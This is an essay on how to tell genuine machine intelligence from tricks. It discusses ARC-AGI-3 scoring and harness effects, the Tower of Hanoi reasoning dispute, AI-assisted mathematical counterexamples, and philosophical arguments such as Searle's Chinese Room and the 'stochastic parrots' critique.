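Unfamiliar problems expose most tricks, just as someone who learned to catch on Earth misjudges a ball on the moon because it follows a different curve. A lookup table has no entry for a question its makers did not foresee, a heuristic fails outside its range, and a shortcut fails when the accidental pattern it relies on is missing. A system that keeps succeeding as the cases change must rely on something the old and new cases share. Success on new problems is therefore the best evidence against trickery that a behavioural test can provide.

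But novelty comes in degrees. A reworded exam question still has the same answer, a new sum uses the same digits as earlier ones, and even a game with strange rules can still have moving objects and walls that stop them. Even people couldn't solve a problem that had nothing in common with anything they had met before. So a tester who calls a problem new has to say how it differs from what the system has already met.

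A problem can be new to a model and still closely resemble problems it trained on, as the first two ARC-AGI puzzle sets show. ARC Prize kept the test puzzles private and made each one unique, so a model could not have memorised them. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's account of its third test, describes how a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any test puzzle will closely resemble one from training.

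ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, whether by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta when the model was given grids of numbers. ARC uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show that the training included millions of imitations.

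### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses games instead of single puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. At launch, the official instructions told a model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to submit a move. The model had to explore, work out the rules, guess the aim and plan its moves. Later levels combine ideas that the player should have learned in earlier ones.

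The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check for overlap within the set, they used program length. Suppose one 1,000-line program solves the first game and another solves the second. If a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer can solve both, it is at most half as long as the two combined, and the games are probably too similar. This check applies the idea behind minimum description length, treating a game as new if knowing how to play the others does little to shorten its description. It can't compare a game with everything in a model's training data, because nobody outside the company that trained the model knows what the data contains.

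Only 25 of the games are public. Of the private games, 55 are for testing companies' models and 55 are for the annual contest. The designers made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from people, so a high public score proves little unless we know how the system got it.

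Automated tests also guarded against lucky wins by checking that a random player could not win any level after the first within a million moves. The tests were less strict for first levels, which are easy. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

### How the scoring works

A player who tries everything will eventually win many games, so ARC-AGI-3 scores the number of actions a player needs as well as whether it wins. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI system needs a, the system's score for the level is

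S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The figure for h comes from tests in which ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. It is roughly the median among those who finished the level. Because of the square, a system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free in this formula, since only moves in the game count. Later levels have more weight, as in this invented game:

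| Level | Weight | Person's actions | System's actions | Level score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 15 | 30 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 40 | unfinished | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | | | | 31.7% |

The system finished four of the five levels but scored less than a third, so a score of 30% does not mean that a system won 30% of its games. A system that finished every level of every game but always took 26% more actions than the person would score about 63%.

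ARC Prize says the maximum score for one level is 115%, but the formula as printed limits the ratio before squaring it, which allows 132%. Either way, finishing one level quickly can make up for finishing another slowly. A separate limit stops the score for a whole game from exceeding the weighted share of levels finished.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished the whole game. OpenAI estimates from the published records of play that the average tester would score 48%.

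### How two settings tripled a score

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the private games used to test models. ARC Prize then studied 160 attempts by two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. The foundation attributed their failure to three recurring types of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

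In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. OpenAI found this puzzling because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that connected the model to the games.

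The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes with them, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 past grids, while a person may need about 50 actions for a single late level.

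OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official set-up.

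These percentages come from the public games, while the 7.8% comes from the harder private ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the second score also comes from the private games, so the comparison doesn't show which model plays better. The comparison within OpenAI's experiment is sound because the model and the games stayed the same.

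Other harnesses raised the same model's score on the same 25 games much further:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's harness | 85.1% |
| Zeng and colleagues' harness | 95.4% |

The NVIDIA system, described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), gives the model a place to run code, a lasting memory and a 50-line guide to the method. The model must state a prediction with each batch of moves, so every batch tests its current idea of the rules. The top figure is slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to rerun any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result.

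### Competence and performance

All four scores come from the same trained network, so the differences between them reflect the test conditions rather than the network's competence. This weakens the earlier diagnosis that the failures were errors in reasoning. A person who forgot their plans after every move would also seem unintelligent to an observer who did not know about the forgetting.

A better score does not always reveal a hidden competence, however, because a harness can also supply part of the answer. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, performed far better when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Blinders lowered his score because they hid the questioner's cues, not because they kept him from showing his arithmetic. We need a way to tell whether a harness removes an obstacle or supplies part of the answer.

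ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness evidently contained a strategy, supplied by people, that suited some games. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses measure their designers' intelligence as well as the model's.

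OpenAI's settings are different because the company had built both for other purposes, and keeping a system's earlier reasoning adds no information about the rules of a particular game. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted this distinction. He ruled out harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this can make companies' results harder to compare.

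NVIDIA's harness falls between the two. Keeping notes and testing predictions would help with almost any unfamiliar problem, but somebody had to tell the model to do it. A student who solves a problem only after a teacher suggests making a table and looking for a pattern has shown some ability, though less than one who thinks of making the table. If a later model keeps notes and tests predictions without being told to, we can credit the whole method to the model.

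### How GPT-6 Astra learned the games

That is roughly what happened two months later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the private games with two general harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before it acts:

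| | Medium effort | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, standard harness | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Score, provider adapter | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Cost, standard harness | $48,000 | $41,000 | $37,000 | $26,000 |
| Cost, provider adapter | $19,000 | $19,000 | $18,000 | $17,000 |

Reducing the effort from maximum to medium lowered Astra's score by 24 points with the standard harness, but made almost no difference with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation of the earlier failure, because a model needs more effort on each turn if it has to reconstruct its reasoning than if it still has that reasoning. Lower effort also cost more money, because Astra took more moves to finish.

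Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A system that tried moves until something worked could not use so few, so the result counts strongly against brute force. Memorized moves can't explain it either, unless the private games leaked. Companies' models receive these games through an outside service, and ARC Prize accepts that this carries a small risk of a leak.

The way Astra played is further evidence. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan ahead. These notes are a world model that people can read, though, like Claude's account of its own addition, they might not match what happens inside Astra. But Astra had never seen these games, so it can't have copied the rules from a textbook. It had to work them out itself, and it then won with very few wasted moves.

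A company could also have trained its model on thousands of imitation games, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. There is no comparable sign of that here, and the private games are meant to be unlike the public ones. Even with such training, the model would still have had to learn each private game as it played. But we could then conclude only that it can learn unfamiliar grid games, rather than unfamiliar things in general.

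A model's score on one ARC test is a poor guide to its score on the next, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. Both could infer a rule from examples they were given, but only Sonnet could do much when it had to find the examples itself. Inkling may have practised more on static puzzles, it may be bad at exploring, or its harness may have suited it badly, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

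### The December results and "No Silver Bullets"

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, but no team claimed its main prize of $700,000.

By then the leading companies' models had come close to the maximum score on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter, but it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, but it is behind GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC Prize's list of best results, with 97.7%. Which model comes first therefore depends on the harness. The adapter scores are more useful to a buyer who wants to know what a model can do in its normal setup. The standard scores are more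 useful for comparing models under the same conditions, though those conditions can handicap one model more than another.

Entries to the ARC-AGI-3 contest must run offline on modest hardware, and their designers may design them specifically for the test. Frieder describes a system built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents test their guesses about a game with short batches of moves. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which remain available after the model's working memory fills up. Nobody adjusted the model's weights using the test games, so everything it learned about them was in those files and its working memory.

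As with the ARC-AGI-2 entry, Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single one. That fairly describes how to get a good score from a limited model on limited hardware. It is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because GPT-6 Astra did better with a general model and an adapter that keeps its reasoning and summarises its history. The two results come from different sets of private games, so the size of the gap means little. Still, a stronger model may have learned to do some of what Frieder had to build around the model. ARC Prize predicted this in April, noting that step-by-step reasoning also began as an outside technique before companies trained models to do it.

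Nearly all of these systems use memory. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's prize for the best paper with a method that gives the model a complete record of what it has seen and done, which it can search with code. It would be odd to call this a trick, since a person who plays an unfamiliar game with a notebook still works out the rules themselves.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

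A year earlier, researchers had argued about a similar question with simpler puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could gradually increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In another, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging blocks.

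The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to write out every move. They did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to reason less, even though they had room to write more. When the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at about the same size. Many readers took this as proof that the models had only imitated reasoning.

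Alex Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with the help of a Claude model. Lawsen later described it as a joke that contained mistakes, but readers can check its two main objections for themselves. One is that some of the river puzzles have no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The experimenters had marked models wrong for failing to solve these puzzles.

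The other objection is that some answers were too long for the models to write out. A tower of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. At about ten tokens a move, the answer for fifteen discs needs about 330,000 tokens, but Claude's limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, the models wrote one.

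A low error rate per move can also make a long answer likely to fail. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the Tower of Hanoi without an error about 77% of the time with eight discs, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. This drop looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model's accuracy per move is the same in all three cases.

These points explain part of the result. Listing the moves for ten discs should take only about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, yet the models were already failing at around that size. The strongest evidence in the Apple paper is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five discs, which take 31 moves, but failed on a river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Neither an output limit nor accumulated slips can easily explain that difference. The Apple researchers suggested that the model had seen few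 of the larger river puzzles because they are rare on the web. If so, its success with the tower depended partly on familiarity.

A model could also write Lawsen's program from memory, because solving the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. Asking for a program removes the problem of length but brings back the problem of familiarity. ARC-AGI-3 avoids both problems, since its levels are short and nobody has published solutions to its private games. The models in the Apple study are long out of date, and their collapse isn't evidence about the models that replaced them. The study is still useful because it shows why neither a failure nor a success should be judged from a score alone.

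### New results in mathematics

A famous open problem is novel in a way that no test designer can create. The answer can't be in the training data because nobody knows it, and many capable people have already tried the obvious methods.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is a good example. It concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. For the map above, the determinant equals 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), reverses it. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original.

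In 2026 a counterexample found with the help of Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. That July, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to have come from brute force.

A counterexample can be much easier to check than to find. Checking one means calculating the determinant, confirming that it is constant, and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The map then has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one place back to both points. Finding a counterexample is harder because there are so many candidates. Three polynomials in three variables, with terms up to the fifth degree, have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would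 be 3^168, or about 10^80, candidates.

A result like this rules out several tricks. The model can't have recalled the answer, unless someone had already solved a famous problem and kept quiet about it. It can't have succeeded by impressing a judge, because anyone can check the calculation. Luck can't explain the result either, because a random string of algebra has practically no chance of settling a conjecture, whereas guessing on a four-option exam still earns about a quarter of the marks. Whatever produced the counterexample had to narrow an enormous range of possibilities to a few worth trying.

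The counterexample does not show how the system narrowed the search. The system may have understood why the conjecture should fail, or it may have used a rule of thumb that happens to suit this family of maps. A proof shows more, because each step has to follow from earlier ones and a reader can see what the argument depends on. But a finished proof leaves out the false starts, so it is poor evidence of how the system found it.

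It is also hard to tell how much credit a model deserves when a person worked with it, as Levent Alpöge did with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. A collaborator who picks the problem, suggests approaches and spots a promising line may contribute a great deal, as a very good harness can. To separate the person's contribution from the model's, we would need the record of the work as well as the result, or repeated attempts with less and less help.

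Published successes are weak evidence of a model's reliability. If a company tries a thousand open problems and reports only the ten it solves, those solutions are no less correct, but readers will overestimate the model's chance of solving the next problem. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. The team cites the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of a fluid under an outside force. It sees the abilities that its games test, such as planning, memory and exploration, in both examples.

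In mathematics, unlike in most subjects, a computer can check an answer exactly. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in April that reasoning models do well where they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback on whether they are right. The impressive mathematical results since then are consistent with that view. Success at ARC-AGI-3 itself is harder to reconcile with it, because the games give very little feedback until a level ends.

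Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

This is mainly a claim about the purpose of mathematics. A proof that no person can follow adds little to human understanding, even if the model that wrote it understands it perfectly. But the word "proxy" is also relevant to whether the models understand. Solving a hard problem has been a reliable sign of understanding in people because they had no other way to do it. We have to test whether the same is true of a model, for example by asking it to use the idea behind its proof on a related problem, or to say which assumptions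 the proof doesn't need.

The medallists' point also applies to the choice of problem. A model that settles a famous conjecture starts with a goal somebody else picked. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to find the goal themselves, but its designers still chose it. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 as a test of new ideas, and Faisal gives early 2027 as the planned launch. The designers will need a way to score ideas they have not thought of themselves.

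## Does explaining how a system works show that it is not intelligent?

Weizenbaum published ELIZA's rules because he believed a program loses its magic once someone explains it. He was right about ELIZA, because readers who learned that it swapped pronouns and filled in templates no longer had any reason to think it understood the conversation. But if every explanation had this effect, a machine could count as intelligent only until someone found out how it worked, even if it solved many unfamiliar problems.

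### The AI effect

AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. This habit is known as the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is remembered for the saying that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The neurobiologist Gilestro gives several examples in *The Mimicry Trap*. Chess seemed a pinnacle of human intelligence until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then people called it mere calculation. People dismissed Go in the same way after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. When language models passed law and medical exams, critics said the exams tested only memory.

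Some of these reversals are reasonable, because people should stop relying on a test that turns out not to measure what they thought it did. People took chess as a sign of intelligence because they assumed that anyone who played it well must have abilities that were useful elsewhere. Deep Blue showed that this assumption was wrong, since it won by searching through enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else. Work on the Winograd schemas similarly showed that a system can work out what a pronoun refers to without having common sense.

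Gilestro also says that critics abandoned the Turing test once models had passed it, but this example is less convincing. Block and Searle published their objections around 1980, when no program was close to passing. Critics who have made the same objection for more than forty years have not changed their standard. The complaint is fairer against people who accept a test in advance, reject it after a machine passes, and cannot say what was wrong with it.

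### Intelligence from unintelligent parts

Suppose a psychologist says that people recognise faces because a region of the brain recognises them. This explains little, because we still need to know how the region does it. A better explanation divides the task among parts that each do less, and keeps dividing until the parts are so simple that nobody would call them intelligent. One such part might be a cell that sends a signal when it receives enough signals from others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an explanation of intelligence has to end this way, because one that still contains an intelligent part is unfinished.

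A common argument, that a machine can't be intelligent because it contains only mechanical parts, would also rule out intelligence in brains. Gottfried Leibniz made an early version of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes. He imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing on one another and nothing that explained a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would likewise see only chemicals passing between cells. Leibniz could accept this consequence for brains, because he thought that perception belonged to a simple substance and not to anything made of parts, but anyone who thinks that brains produce intelligence needs a different argument against machines.

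Gilestro suggests that we judge machines more harshly because we can see how they work, while our ignorance of the brain makes it seem special. This "transparency bias" is plausible, but we know less about the machines than it implies. Engineers know the arithmetic that a neural network performs, just as they know what each transistor in a computer does, but they can't tell from this whether the system is playing chess or calculating wages.

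### Explaining and explaining away

Some explanations show that an ability was never there. Pfungst showed that Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, stopped tapping as soon as the questioner's head moved, so he was responding to the movement rather than calculating. Other explanations describe how an ability works. Schoolchildren add long numbers by following the steps of column addition, and the fact that no single step can add two long numbers doesn't show that the children can't add.

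The two explanations predict different results. If Hans relied on the questioner's head movements, he should have failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and he did. If a child uses column addition, she should succeed with numbers she has never seen, apart from occasional slips. An explanation shows that an ability is missing when it predicts failures that someone with the ability would not have. Saying that every step is mechanical predicts no failures, so it can't show that an ability is missing.

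### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle thought he had an argument against every program, whatever its steps. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a reply to researchers who said that their programs understood stories. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never said so.

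Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. To someone outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but Searle understands only the English ones.

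The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the argument in three steps, which amount to this:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, then some program would make anything that ran it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks because of its biological powers, and he allowed that another machine with equivalent powers could think too.

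### The systems reply

The most common reply to Searle is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, just as a processor is only one part of a computer. The whole system also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the notes he makes, and it might understand Chinese even though he does not. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain can.

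Searle replied by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the work in his head and leaves the room, so that the entire system is inside him. The man still doesn't know that the Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. Searle argued that the system can't understand Chinese either, because it is now just a part of him.

That last step doesn't follow, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. In a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of the brain solve the equations involved, even in people who couldn't solve them on paper.

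The philosopher David Cole asks what would happen if the people outside asked the room personal questions in Chinese, such as how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would describe someone whose memories and opinions differed from Searle's, and a program could even give answers in Korean that described a third person. Cole concludes that if running the program produced any understanding, it would not be Searle's, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against such understanding.

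These replies show that Searle hasn't proved his second step in the sense he needs, but they don't show that the system understands anything. Searle complained that his critics simply insisted that the system must understand because its answers were good. To go further, we would have to know how the program produces those answers.

### What the rule book has to contain

Searle says very little about the program. "I can have any formal program you like," he writes, "but I still understand nothing." He meant this to make the argument general, but it leaves readers judging very different rule books by imagining the same room. Schank's programs could answer a few questions about a restaurant, whereas the book in the room must keep up any conversation that a Chinese speaker could. It can't be Block's table of complete conversations, which would not fit in the universe, and a book of ELIZA's tricks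 would soon give poor answers. The book would need rules for keeping track of what people had said, drawing conclusions and producing replies that nobody had written in advance.

Levesque designed his number-adding room to show that Searle's answer to the systems reply fails. A man who had memorised the pamphlet and a man who had somehow memorised the table would both think of themselves as matching shapes according to rules, but only the first could add. We can find this difference by reading their books, but not by asking the men what they understand.

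Searle could reply that producing the right digits is different from knowing that "7" stands for seven. This distinction is reasonable, and it matters more for words like "hamburger" than for arithmetic. Some critics suggested connecting the program to a robot with cameras and arms, so that its word for "hamburger" would have some connection to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. But many philosophers think that a word gets its meaning partly from causal connections with the world, and the man in the room would not know about those connections.

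The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Searle continued to treat meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness. If he is right, his argument may show that a program doesn't produce conscious understanding. It would still leave open whether a program can be intelligent without being conscious.

The size of a modern rule book also makes the man's impressions a poor guide to whether the system understands. A language model with 70 billion settings needs roughly two arithmetic operations per setting to produce one token, so the man, doing one operation a second without a break, would need about 4,400 years to produce the first token. He would see only pairs of numbers, so he could not notice patterns like the circles in Llama, which researchers found by comparing its activity across many questions.

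### "Stochastic parrots"

Critics of language models often argue from how the models were trained. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", according to how likely they are to occur together and without reference to meaning. They called it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that this was part of a broader criticism of large models, which also covered the sources of their data and the harms of artificial text. Others then treated the phrase as a complete account of what models are. Gilestro adds that in early 2021 the debate was mainly about BERT and GPT-2, which were far weaker than later models.

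The claim that a language model only stitches together familiar words can be partly tested. All text consists of familiar words, so the claim is interesting only if the pieces are long or the method of joining them is crude. Neither is true when Llama adds numbers, which it does with neurons that it also uses for questions about months and hours. The description may still fit other outputs, such as boilerplate or a famous passage that a model has memorised.

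Gilestro argues that models are too small to store their training text. A model with 70 billion settings takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text takes up at least 4,000, nearly thirty times as much. This rules out a complete copy, but it doesn't prove that the model extracted general rules, because it could also have kept common passages and lost the rest. Studies of the model's mechanism are better evidence of whether it extracted such rules.

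The claim that models work without reference to meaning is harder to test, because it depends on what meaning is. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, uses "semantics" for the relations between a system and the outside world. He concludes that language models work with syntax, the relations among the words themselves. But he also compares the parrot description with a similar description of people. A brain "at bottom" fires neurons, and almost everyone agrees that this produces meaning. Describing the lowest level of a system therefore doesn't show whether the system works with meaning.

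### What training rewards and what the network learns

People who say a model is "just predicting the next word" confuse what a network is rewarded for with the method it learns for earning the reward. The small network that added modulo 113 earned the same reward first by memorising and later by using rotations, so we can't tell from the reward alone which method a network has learned.

Lin similarly distinguishes the objective of a model's initial training from the system that people eventually use. Further training on instructions and human preferences changes the same internal settings, and companies then add search, memory and other tools. Lin's example is GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while the best model without such tools scored 0.44. GeneGPT still predicted one token at a time, but some of those tokens formed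 requests to a database.

This is a good reason to test the whole system if we want to find out what it can do. It is weaker evidence about what the model understands, because the databases supplied much of the information. If a model can select when to look something up and what to search for, we should credit it with that skill rather than with knowledge of genetics.

Knowing a system's training objective does help us predict its mistakes. Rapaport gives the example of "pigs fly", a phrase people may well write more often than "pigs walk". If so, a system that had learned only which words tend to follow which would be more likely to say that pigs fly than that they walk. Training on prediction rewards likely text, whether or not it is true, so we should look for errors where likely text is false. In a physics textbook or a list of sums, likely text is mostly true, and the best way to predict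 it may be to work out the right answer.

### Two ways to debunk a model's abilities

Deflationism is the view that we can explain the behaviour of language models without crediting them with understanding or other mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two strategies that deflationists use and argues that neither defeats the opposing view in general.

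According to the robustness strategy, if a model fails tasks that an ability should make easy, that ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning only when no other explanation of the failure is as good. For example, older models often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters, so the mistake has more to do with its input than with its reasoning.

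Another of their examples is an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When testers changed the riddle so that the mother died instead, models still gave the old answer. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with the many people who, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" without noticing that the question should have said Noah.

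The comparison shows that a mistake of this kind doesn't prove a general inability to reason. The answer is still a bad one, because in both cases it came from a familiar association rather than from what the question said. How much such mistakes matter depends on how common they are and on whether the person or model can correct them after a second look. The robustness strategy is strong when the failures are widespread and follow the pattern that a particular trick would produce, as they did with Clever Hans, but much weaker when it rests on a single embarrassing answer.

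Deflationists who use the etiological strategy argue from causes. They explain a model's behaviour by its training or its calculations, and conclude that we don't need to mention understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the deflationist's is better. "It multiplies grids of numbers" doesn't compete with "it works out the sum", any more than a description of a child's neurons would. "It predicts the next token" is true but uninformative, because it fits every possible output. A model predicts a token whether it answers "36 + 59" with 95 or 94. The finding that Claude combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit is more useful, because it suggests that a poor estimate would be more likely to lead to 85 or 105 than to 94.

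The etiological strategy does succeed in some cases. If a model reports that it is in pain, its training on human descriptions of pain can explain the report without assuming any pain, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this explanation competes with the one that the model is in pain. Claude's training text is likewise enough to explain why it mistakenly said it had carried the 1.

Some deflationists go further and argue that the way a model is trained makes understanding impossible. Bender and colleagues wrote that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model could still learn to represent what people intend, because this would help it predict their words or get higher ratings for its answers. That is plausible, but they don't show that it happens, and a model's training history can't establish whether it understands.

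Their own position, "modest inflationism", is that we can credit models with knowledge, beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, but should be much more cautious about consciousness. On one undemanding account of belief, a belief is an internal state that represents something and affects behaviour in the right way. Researchers can look for such states. In the Othello network, they changed the record of a disc, and the network's moves changed to match.

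Grzankowski and colleagues also count people's readiness to describe models in mental terms as some evidence that the models have mental states, though later findings can overturn it. This is the weakest part of their case. People were just as ready to confide in ELIZA, and its script showed that they had been wrong about it.

### The 2026 exchange on human-level intelligence

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by four researchers at the University of California San Diego, two of them philosophers. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered that it does. They used a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They required strong performance across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, but not perfection or a human way of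 working.

Chen and colleagues considered three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The first includes basic conversation, the second includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They held that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that few people reach the third. Models have since helped to settle famous problems in mathematics, so the evidence from performance is now stronger.

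Chen and colleagues mainly argue that, in fairness, we should judge machines the way we judge other people. According to the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, we credit people with intelligence based on what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive.

The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that their definition can't tell intelligence from mimicry. If "cognitive" tasks are simply those that need intelligence, the definition is circular. It is also too broad, like a definition of gold as a yellowish metal. A miner could not use that definition to prove he had found gold, because pyrite, or fool's gold, also meets it. Feser adds that abilities in mathematics and language are results of intelligence, not intelligence itself. In his view, intelligence is the capacity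 to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

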